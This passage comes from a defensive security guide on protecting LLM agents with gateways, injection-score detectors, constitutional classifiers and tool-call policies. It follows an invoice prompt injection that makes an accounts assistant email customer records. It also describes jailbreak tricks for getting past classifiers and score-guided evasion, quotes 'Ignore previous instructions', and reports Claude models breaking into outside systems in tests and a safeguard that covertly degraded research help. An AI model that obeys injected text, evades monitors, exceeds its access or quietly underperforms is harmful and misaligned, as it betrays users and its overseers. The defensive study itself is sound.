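Molteni, in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, divides the work similarly. A proxy can reduce prompt injections, leaks of sensitive data and floods of requests, but developers have to deal with insecure plugins and excessive permissions in the application itself.

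### One request through a gateway

Suppose the company puts a gateway between the accounts assistant and its model provider. When the clerk asks for a summary of the day's invoices, the application assembles the prompt as before but sends it to the gateway.

The gateway starts with authentication. It typically keeps the provider's API keys, the secret codes that give access to a paid account, and issues each application a separate key that the company can limit or cancel. LLMProxy's *Security Overview* describes a small open-source gateway that requires a valid login for all its administrative pages except four listed addresses, so a new page still requires a login even if its developer forgets to write a check for it.

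Normalisation then puts the request into a standard form, because providers use different message formats and an attacker can write the same words in many ways. JSON, the usual format for these requests, allows a numeric code in place of any letter, and an outsider can hide instructions in invisible characters, as in the invoice fraud aimed at email agents. LLMProxy scans the raw bytes for 11 injection patterns before it decodes anything. This rejects crude attacks with little computation, but it can miss a phrase that appears only after decoding, so later stages must examine the decoded text. The gateway should also forward exactly the text it examined, because an attacker may be able to hide instructions in any difference between the two versions.

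Detectors come next. In Cloudflare's product, one module looks for personal data, while the model Llama Guard 3 labels each prompt safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe prompts to one or more of 13 categories, such as hate or self-harm. When Radwan and Deschamps described the product, it was in beta and did not yet detect injections or jailbreaks. It would therefore have been of little use against the invoice, which contains nothing hateful or violent. LLMProxy scores text for signs of injection and tracks the scores across a conversation to catch users who escalate gradually.

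The policy turns these results into a decision. An administrator can block every prompt labelled unsafe, or only log some categories for review. Other rules need no detector. For example, a sample LLMProxy configuration limits each request to 512 kilobytes and 50 messages, and allows 60 requests a minute. These limits cap the cost of abuse and the number of attempts an attacker can make in an hour, but they do not detect attacks.

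If the policy allows the request, the gateway attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. It can also remove personal data first. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes replacing a user's email address with a generic one, so the provider never receives the real address, and then restoring the real address in the answer.

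The gateway can also inspect the model's reply. FINOS suggests looking for private data, answers of unusual length, and answers in the wrong format or language. It also recommends watching for stock refusal phrases, since a series of refusals may mean that someone is probing for a weakness.

The clerk's single request passes through the gateway three times, first for the database query, then for the email to the attacker and finally for the summary. On the second pass, the gateway has both the records and the outside address, so it can withhold the tool call. For this to work, the gateway must be able to identify which argument of which tool holds the recipient, and the application must run only the calls that the gateway returns. A gateway that inspects only prompts could not block the email this way. The Cloudflare product that Radwan and Deschamps described did not yet inspect replies,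 though this was on its roadmap.

Finally, the gateway keeps a log. Cloudflare's product logs the detectors' results but not the prompt, which protects users' privacy. After a theft, though, an investigator working from that log alone could not read the hidden instructions. A company that stores full prompts has better evidence, but it also has a second copy of its confidential data to protect.

### What a gateway gains and what it misses

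The main benefit of a central layer is consistency. A company with several models can apply one policy to all of them, including those it runs itself. If it changes provider, it can keep the same policy, budgets and log format. The central record may also reveal patterns that wouldn't be visible in any single application's records, such as the same hidden sentence in emails to ten departments.

The same policy may not give the same protection after a model change, because the new model may follow injections that the old one ignored. The company should therefore repeat its tests after each change. The gateway also has to be on every route, because a developer can bypass its checks by connecting directly to a provider unless the company's network blocks such connections.

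The gateway cannot supervise tools that some providers run on their own servers, such as web search. In a single call, the model might read a hostile page and then put customer data into a search query, and the gateway would receive only the finished reply. It can, however, refuse requests that switch these tools on.

If the attacker sends the invoice as a scan, a detector that reads only text will miss the instructions, but a model that accepts images can read them. The gateway can extract text from images and decode common schemes such as base64, but it cannot anticipate every encoding, as Glukhov and colleagues' argument about secret codes shows.

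A gateway in front of someone else's model has no access to the activations that Ye and colleagues used to measure role confusion. It also has no record of the user's permissions. A request may identify the accounts application and even the particular clerk it came from, but the rules about whose payment history that clerk may read are in the customer database. The application could send this information with each request, but the gateway's checks would then depend on the application sending it correctly.

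For the accounts assistant, the rule about recipients therefore fits best at the tool boundary, and the database should enforce the clerk's permissions. The gateway is a good place for budgets, filtering and the shared log.

### Failing open, failing closed and the cost of waiting

Every check sometimes crashes or takes too long. When this happens, a layer that fails open lets the request through, while one that fails closed refuses it.

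Suppose a detector is unavailable for 0.1% of requests. Failing closed would block one legitimate request in 1,000, while failing open would leave one attack in 1,000 unexamined, a share that an attacker could raise by overloading the detector. With more checks, failing closed stops more legitimate tasks. An agent that makes ten model calls per task, each with three independent checks that work 99.9% of the time, completes about 97% of its tasks (0.999^30 ≈ 0.970). Retrying failed checks would recover many of the rest.

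Cloudflare's product limits each analysis to two seconds and then uses whichever results are ready. If Llama Guard has not finished, a rule that blocks prompts labelled unsafe has no label to check, so the prompt would go through. Allowing prompts through after a timeout is sensible for a public chatbot whose worst output is an offensive remark, but a poor choice for an assistant that can send payments, because an attacker may be able to write a prompt that takes unusually long to analyse.

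A company can decide separately for each action whether to allow it when the injection detector fails. If the detector times out, the accounts assistant could still summarise invoices for the clerk but lose its email and database tools until the detector recovers. An undetected injected instruction then couldn't make the assistant send email or access the database.

Running checks in parallel reduces the delay. Three checks that take 50, 120 and 400 milliseconds add 570 milliseconds if they run one after another, but 400 if they run together. Radwan and Deschamps chose the parallel design, so their total delay depends on the slowest detector, not the number of detectors. In an agent, the delay still recurs at each step, so 400 milliseconds becomes four seconds over ten model calls. A judge model is usually among the slower checks, and FINOS warns of the extra computation needed to run a second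 LLM for every query.

Streaming makes the choice harder. Most chat applications display a reply word by word as the model produces it, but a filter that needs the whole answer has to hold it back until the end. FINOS describes an alternative in which the application shows the text immediately and removes it if the filter finds a problem, but the user may already have read it. Removal may also come too late to stop the image trick, even if the clerk has read nothing, because the browser may already have loaded the image. An application can stream plain text while holding back images, links and tool calls until the checks finish.

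### A gateway as a target

A gateway that manages every provider account and reads every prompt is an attractive target for attackers. LiteLLM, one of the most popular open-source gateways, connects applications to more than 100 providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) cites data from the cloud-security company Wiz that found LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. In 2026, LiteLLM's developers had to deal with several serious flaws and two malicious releases.

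LiteLLM disclosed one flaw in April, in the code that checks a caller's key. SecurityWeek reported that this code was open to SQL injection because it did not pass the caller's text as a separate parameter. Anyone who could connect to the gateway could exploit the flaw without logging in, and attackers used it within days of its disclosure to get at database tables with sensitive information. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected.

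The flaws that Shriki described in September were worse in some respects. LiteLLM can connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface, and it had separate login code for these connections. That code had to accept both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub. If a credential failed the check for LiteLLM keys, the code opened a session anyway in case it was an outside token. The login check therefore failed open and accepted any string of characters.

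An intruder could then run any tool the gateway made available to all callers. Depending on the configuration, these tools might query databases, read code repositories or write files. No model was involved, so the intruder needed no prompt injection, and a detector that examines prompts would have had nothing to check. Wiz observed attacks on decoy servers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

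Another weakness was in LiteLLM's guardrail feature, which let administrators write their own checks in Python. A flaw in this feature allowed anyone with administrator access to take full control of the server. That access was easy to get on 9.6% of the 3,074 installations that Wiz found on the public internet, because they accepted the default master key or required no login. LiteLLM has since released patches for these flaws, but anyone with administrator access can still get cloud credentials by another route, which LiteLLM does not treat as a vulnerability.

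The malicious releases reached LiteLLM's users through its normal distribution channels. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the first, on 24 March, when two altered versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. These versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software.

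The second attack was possible because in May the company accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running agents (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). Staff removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system, where they found a token with full control of the company's code repositories. They used the token to switch off protections and point the release process at their own code.

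Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. The attacker published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

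A company can limit the damage from such an attack in advance by setting low spending limits on the gateway's provider keys, keeping the gateway's administrative pages off the internet and storing credentials for sensitive tools elsewhere. It can also pin the exact version it installs and update only after a delay. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image pinned the versions of its components. In October the attacker published malicious images as well, but an installation that stayed on an earlier version would have avoided both releases.

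### Boundaries that exist only if someone configures them

The 295 open LiteLLM installations had a login system that their owners had left on its default setting or never switched on. Sandboxes can have similar gaps. Microsoft presents MXC as restricting which network domains an agent can reach, but a Microsoft README for the code lists outbound blocking and host filtering as not yet supported on Windows. A developer who read only the announcement might assume a protection that their version lacks. In tests that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left their environment connected to the internet, although they had been told it was simulated.

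The company should therefore test each boundary from the inside. A short program in the accounts assistant's sandbox can try to contact a server that is not on the allow-list, read a forbidden file and call the model provider directly. All three attempts should fail. The company should repeat the test after every update, because a firewall change or a new tool can open a route without anyone noticing.

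Even a well-configured boundary doesn't cover agents that the company doesn't know about. Microsoft addressed this problem in October 2026 with controls that treat AI agents as potentially dangerous insiders. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents the controls as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, reports that Microsoft's tools can now find 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Anthropic and OpenAI products, and that the company is extending its identity system to give agents their own identities.

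Each agent also gets a risk score that rises when its behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the system may restrict the agent to read-only access. It can then require human approval for important actions and finally isolate or stop the agent. An agent receives only the access its current task needs, only while the task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for. The monitoring runs outside the agent's sandbox, so a compromised agent cannot switch it off without first escaping. This corresponds to Anderson's condition that a monitor be tamper-proof.

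Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) cites a report that these controls were still in private preview in October, with a broader release planned for Microsoft's Ignite conference in November. They require either a subscription at $99 per user per month or a combination of other paid products. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) presents the approach as an alternative to both blanket blocking and unrestricted access.

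The cap on authority would not have helped against the invoice theft, because the assistant used only permissions that the clerk also had. Limiting access to the task would have stopped it if "summarise the invoices" came with permission to read email and nothing else. The risk score would have helped only if it rose quickly enough, because the first reduction in access still lets an agent read customer records, and the assistant needed just two tool calls to send them out.

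## Setting and using threat scores

A threat score is a number that a detector gives to a piece of text or an action to show how much it resembles an attack. Microsoft's risk score for agents is an example. The company running the detector chooses a threshold, the score at which its software blocks, challenges, logs or escalates the text or action. A score is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how the detector computes it and how rare attacks are in the company's traffic.

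### How a detector produces a score

The simplest detectors add up weights for suspicious patterns. "Ignore previous instructions" might count for 0.6, a mention of the system prompt for 0.3 and a run of invisible characters for 0.4. The hidden text in the invoice, a polite request to forward customer records for reconciliation, matches none of these and scores 0. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses 26 pattern detectors as the baseline for its experiments.

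A similarity detector stores known attacks as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It scores a new text by its distance from the nearest stored attack. This catches many paraphrases, but it may miss a new kind of attack that is unlike any stored one, and it may flag a harmless text that quotes an old attack, such as a security newsletter.

A classifier trained on labelled examples computes a raw value z, called a logit, and usually converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A judge model can also provide a score. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two general-purpose models a user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of the answer "Yes" relative to "No".

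A score between 0 and 1 is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are attacks. Many detectors are poorly calibrated. When Liu ran published detectors on harmless tool outputs, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose half of the calibration examples were attacks, and 90% of the texts that scored 0.9 were attacks, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack in real use, and the prompts are otherwise similar to the calibration examples, the odds fall to 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. A text that scores 0.9 then has less than a 1% chance of being an attack.

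### Cloudflare's scale and how to tune it

Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, the product that Radwan and Deschamps described, is now called AI Security for Apps and now scores prompts for injection. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, a lower score means a more likely attack. Scores of 1–19 indicate a high likelihood, 20–49 a moderate one and 50–99 a low one.

Cloudflare suggests three cut-offs. Blocking scores below 20 stops the clearest attacks but may miss subtler ones. Blocking below 30 is meant as a good balance for most applications, and blocking below 50 catches more attacks but also more legitimate prompts. The documentation gives no miss or false alarm rates for these cut-offs, so customers have to measure these rates on their own traffic.

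The recommended procedure starts with a rule that logs prompts scoring below a cut-off, such as 40, without blocking them. Staff review the logged prompts and their scores. They lower the cut-off, perhaps to 25, if the log includes legitimate prompts, and raise it, perhaps to 50, if attacks are getting through. Once they are confident in the rule, they switch it from logging to blocking.

This procedure is better at revealing false alarms than misses. An injection that scores 70 does not appear in a log of prompts below 40, so staff have to find it another way, such as by sending known attacks through the detector or reading a random sample of high-scoring prompts. Golub and Silverstein (2026), in *Bring 0DIN Defense to LiteLLM in Five Minutes*, recommend running their own detector for two weeks in "shadow" mode, where it scores everything and blocks nothing. That records every score, but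 somebody still has to identify the attacks, and two weeks of ordinary traffic may contain very few.

Scales also differ between vendors. In LLMProxy, the small open-source gateway, a high score means a likely attack (*Injection Scoring & Trajectory Detection*). A company that switched from Cloudflare to LLMProxy and kept a "block below" rule would block its safest prompts and let the most likely attacks through. Even when two detectors' scales run in the same direction, equal scores may not mean equal risk.

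According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a special score of 100 means Cloudflare did not score the request. A rule that blocks scores below 20 therefore lets unscored prompts through. A company that wants to fail closed has to add a rule that blocks a score of 100.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Suppose a gateway handles a million prompts a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks. Its detector has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it catches 950 attacks and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate prompts. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alerts are for actual attacks, although the detector classifies about 99% of all prompts correctly.

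If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on f. Cutting the miss rate to zero would barely change the 9%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The table shows the daily results for Cloudflare's three cut-offs, using invented error rates.

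| Block scores below | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 30 | 5% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% | 980 | 20 | 39,960 | 2% |

Raising the cut-off from 20 to 30 stops 150 more attacks but causes 8,991 more false alarms, or about 60 for each extra attack stopped. Raising it again to 50 causes 999 more false alarms for each further attack stopped. The second change is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 999 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate prompt. That may be true for an assistant that can send payments, but it is unlikely for one that recommends recipes.

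False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a single task can involve many pieces of text. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, and its errors are independent, a task with ten outputs has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm.

As with any repeatable filter, a fixed cut-off leaves the misses in place: the 50 attacks missed at 30 will get through again tomorrow.

### Blocking, challenging and other responses

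Blocking turns every false alarm into a refused request. An attacker who is blocked also learns that the attempt failed, which makes it easier to try another wording.

Cloudflare suggests responding to moderate scores more gently, with a "managed challenge" that checks whether a visitor is likely to be a person or an automated program. This slows down someone who uses a script to send thousands of prompts. It would not stop the invoice theft, because the clerk using the assistant would pass the check.

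Logging doesn't interrupt anyone, but it only helps if someone reads the log in time. A score can at least put the most serious cases first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation, identify the type of any harm and assign a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

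On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude attacks that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

An application can also send suspicious text to a slower, more accurate detector. Suppose this second detector examines the 10,940 daily alerts, confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. That leaves 855 real alerts and about 200 false ones, so 81% are real. However, the second detector dismisses 95 real attacks, and it cannot catch the 50 that the first detector never flagged.

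Adding up scores over a session can catch someone who escalates gradually. In LLMProxy's example, four messages score 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6. Each score is below the blocking threshold, but the rising trend triggers an alert. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new session for each attempt. The method is also poorly suited to indirect injections like the one in the invoice, where a single text contains the whole attack.

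Combining signals can reduce false alarms. One of Cloudflare's sample rules blocks a prompt only if its injection score is below 30 and a separate score suggests that the sender is a bot. Suppose the injection detector misses 5% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%, while another signal misses 20% and has a false alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the results for a million prompts are:

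| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detector alone | 5% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 |
| Block if both signals agree | 24% | 0.05% | 760 | about 500 |
| Block if either signal fires | 1% | 5.95% | 990 | about 59,400 |

Requiring both signals means that 60% of alerts are real attacks, but nearly five times as many attacks get through. These numbers change when the detectors make the same mistakes, as real ones often do. The second signal also has to suit the attack. Cloudflare's bot rule would let the invoice through because the request comes from a human clerk. Another sample rule requires personal data in the prompt, which would hardly help an accounts department because ordinary invoices also contain names and addresses.

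Finally, a suspicious score can make the application withdraw the assistant's email and database tools for the rest of the task, as it might when a detector times out. A false alarm would then inconvenience the clerk without blocking the whole answer, so the company can set a stricter threshold. However, an attack that scores as harmless would still have access to all the tools. Withdrawing the tools whenever the assistant reads outside text, as in Dongol's example, avoids this weakness but interrupts more legitimate work.

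### Detectors on unfamiliar text

Published accuracy figures often come from tests on text similar to the detector's training data. Liu instead tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents receive. Two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to collect outputs that were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the same environments and collected the outputs that changed.

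The detectors' false alarm rates on harmless outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. One popular detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so a test on emails would not have revealed the problem. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one collection of agent tasks tended to do so on the other.

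Attack detection transferred much less well. Liu set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on the collection being tested, which is somewhat generous to the detectors, since a company would have to choose the threshold in advance. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench.

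Liu traced PIGuard's result to its training data, which included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Mozilla.ai had compared nine detectors in 2025 using BIPIA's email and table tasks, and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard's training data also contained most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose wording was in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording alone did not help.

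Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent collections. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. These results cover fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and Liu treats them as upper bounds because an attacker who adapts to the detector would evade it more often.

Detection also depended on the attacker's goal. One of the judge models caught more than 60% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. An invoice that makes the assistant report a false bank account is an attack of the second kind, and a company worried about this should include such cases in its tests. Liu had asked the judges about unwanted actions, so a different question might have produced better results.

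Detectors can also wrongly flag harmless text that resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on legitimate prompts about security and similar subjects. On ordinary test data, one detector had an F1 score above 0.98. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, and its maximum is 1. But that detector wrongly flagged about a third of the security-related prompts that came from public collections.

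Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts. They also trained the detectors on extra harmless examples that looked like attacks. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar test prompts they had put together, but many remained on prompts from outside sources. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't predict false alarm rates in normal use. They are a warning for companies whose users write about security, such as a software firm or an IT help desk.

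Detectors made different errors when the subject of the text changed. One caught nearly all attacks in text on other subjects but only 43.5% in text about code. Another caught as many attacks in legal text as before but wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also tests detectors on unfamiliar data, including a set that combines real injections with harmless prompts containing attack-like words.

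### Why the area under the curve misleads

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve shows the share of attacks caught at each false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

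A company that can tolerate a false alarm rate of at most 1% will use only the leftmost hundredth of this curve, which can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under it. A detector's AUC can therefore rise substantially through improvements at false alarm rates the company would not accept.

In Liu's tests, a small detector called Sheltron was given the user's request as an additional input, a use its documentation doesn't describe. This raised its AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. A buyer should ask for the share caught at that false alarm rate, measured on text like their own, and for the number of tasks that false alarms would stop.

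### Constitutional classifiers

A rule about tool calls cannot stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the harm is in the text. The best-documented defence for such cases is Anthropic's series of constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for the model's output. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

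*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, this system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system also needed 23.7% more computation and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways around that design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. The attacker could also have the model replace dangerous words with innocent ones, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. These tricks also made the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

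The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about secret codes does not apply to this kind of filter. The new classifier was more robust, but it increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half, so the team looked for a way to use it less often.

The final system is a cascade, in which a cheap detector examines everything and a costlier one examines only what the first finds suspicious. The cheap detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. These already exist when the model writes its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It averages its results over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on a small Claude model,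 and a weighted average of the two logits decides the outcome:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. In a one-month trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores also works better than using either alone because they make somewhat different errors.

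To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Number per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Share of real traffic refused |
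|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single discovery. If attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would extend to about 0.028 per 1,000, above the rate measured for the oldest design in the table. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, in 1,736 hours of work on the final system. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and considerable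 effort.

The system is still strong evidence that scores can make dangerous text much harder to obtain with little disruption to ordinary users. But most application developers can't copy it, because a probe requires access to the model's activations. The results also come from attempts to obtain weapons information, so they don't show how well the same design would detect instructions hidden in an invoice.

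When a miss could be catastrophic, a company can set the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which makes false alarms less disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch in June 2026.

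Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a margin so wide that it blocked nearly all biology queries, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August the company rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Moving the threshold alone would have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. Retraining can reduce both the harmless requests blocked and the harmful ones missed, and Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests.

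The wide margin didn't prevent a serious jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that prompted the controls, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That figure applies to one known technique and does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones. Anthropic still relies on such safeguards, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives them as the reason it can offer Fable to everyone.

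### How scores go wrong

A vendor can change a detector without telling its customers. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter sent the question to a weaker model. Days later, the same question got a normal answer (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). That change was an improvement, but an update can also cause new misses.

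Updating a detector can make its old threshold useless. Shire and Kim trained the same type of detector five times on the same data, changing only the random starting conditions, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company that keeps a threshold of 0.5 through an update may therefore end up with a much stricter or looser filter. It should record the detector's version with each score and rerun a fixed set of attacks and legitimate prompts after every update. Staying on one version avoids these shifts, but the detector will gradually miss more new attacks.

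Sometimes no detector is running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A dashboard that shows only alerts looks the same when the detector isn't scoring requests as when there are no attacks. It should also show how many requests the detector scored, and staff can send a harmless test attack every hour to confirm that an alert appears.

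An attacker who sees the exact threat score can change a prompt one word at a time, keeping each change that lowers the score, until the prompt passes. LLMProxy therefore returns the same refusal for every blocked prompt and records the score only in its internal log. The attacker still learns whether each attempt passed, which is enough for a slower search. Hiding the score also gives little protection if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

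Secrecy can also harm honest users. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that covertly made the model less effective at certain AI research tasks. After widespread criticism, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A company can tell users that a filter acted, and let them appeal, without publishing the score.

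Shire and Kim tested only English, so their results don't cover other languages, such as the text of a Polish invoice. They did include attacks disguised with numbers in place of letters, lookalike characters from other alphabets and invisible characters, which a multilingual model may still read easily.

Even the label on a text can change the result. When Liu marked harmless τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of using a general label, Sheltron's false alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Several of the detectors that Liu tested also accept only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and for most of them Liu's tests cut off anything longer. If an attacker places instructions on the third page of an invoice, such a setup scores only the first page. The company can avoid this by splitting long documents into overlapping pieces and using the most suspicious score, although each extra piece adds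 another chance of a false alarm.

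## Authorising actions by rule and sending doubtful ones to a person

When the accounts assistant proposes a tool call, a monitor can decide on it by checking it against a written policy, without a threat score. The decision is only as good as the policy, which someone has to write, and no set of rules can settle every call.

### One policy in four versions

The simplest policy is a list of allowed tools. The accounts assistant may read email, query the customer database and send email, and the monitor blocks everything else. This stops an injection from making the assistant delete files or run a command. It doesn't stop the invoice theft, which uses only tools on the list.

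A stronger policy also checks arguments. Suppose the company's domain is ourfirm.example, and the monitor allows an email only if the text in the "to" field ends with those characters. The theft now fails because the attacker's address ends differently. But an attacker can still get past this check by registering notourfirm.example, which ends with the same characters but which the mail software treats as a different domain, or by putting the outside address in the copy field, which the monitor doesn't check.

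To prevent this, the monitor converts arguments to canonical form, one standard way of writing each value, before checking them. It splits every recipient field into separate addresses, requires an exact match for each domain, and refuses anything it cannot parse. For file paths and web addresses, it works out which file or server they lead to. As at a gateway, the tool must then receive exactly what the monitor checked, in this case the parsed addresses. These checks stop disguised arguments, but they still let the assistant email any colleague at any time, so an injection could make it send a phishing link to the whole company.

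The strictest version ties permissions to the current task. If the clerk asks for a summary of the day's invoices, the assistant may read the day's email and do nothing else. If the clerk asks it to tell a supplier when an invoice will be paid, the policy for that task might be:

```
allow read_email  when sender is billing@supplier.example
allow send_email  when the only recipient is billing@supplier.example, once
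refuse everything else
```

This also lets the assistant write to suppliers, which the rule about company recipients had prevented. An attacker who controls the model can now affect only the content of one message to one supplier.

### Four monitors and two real models

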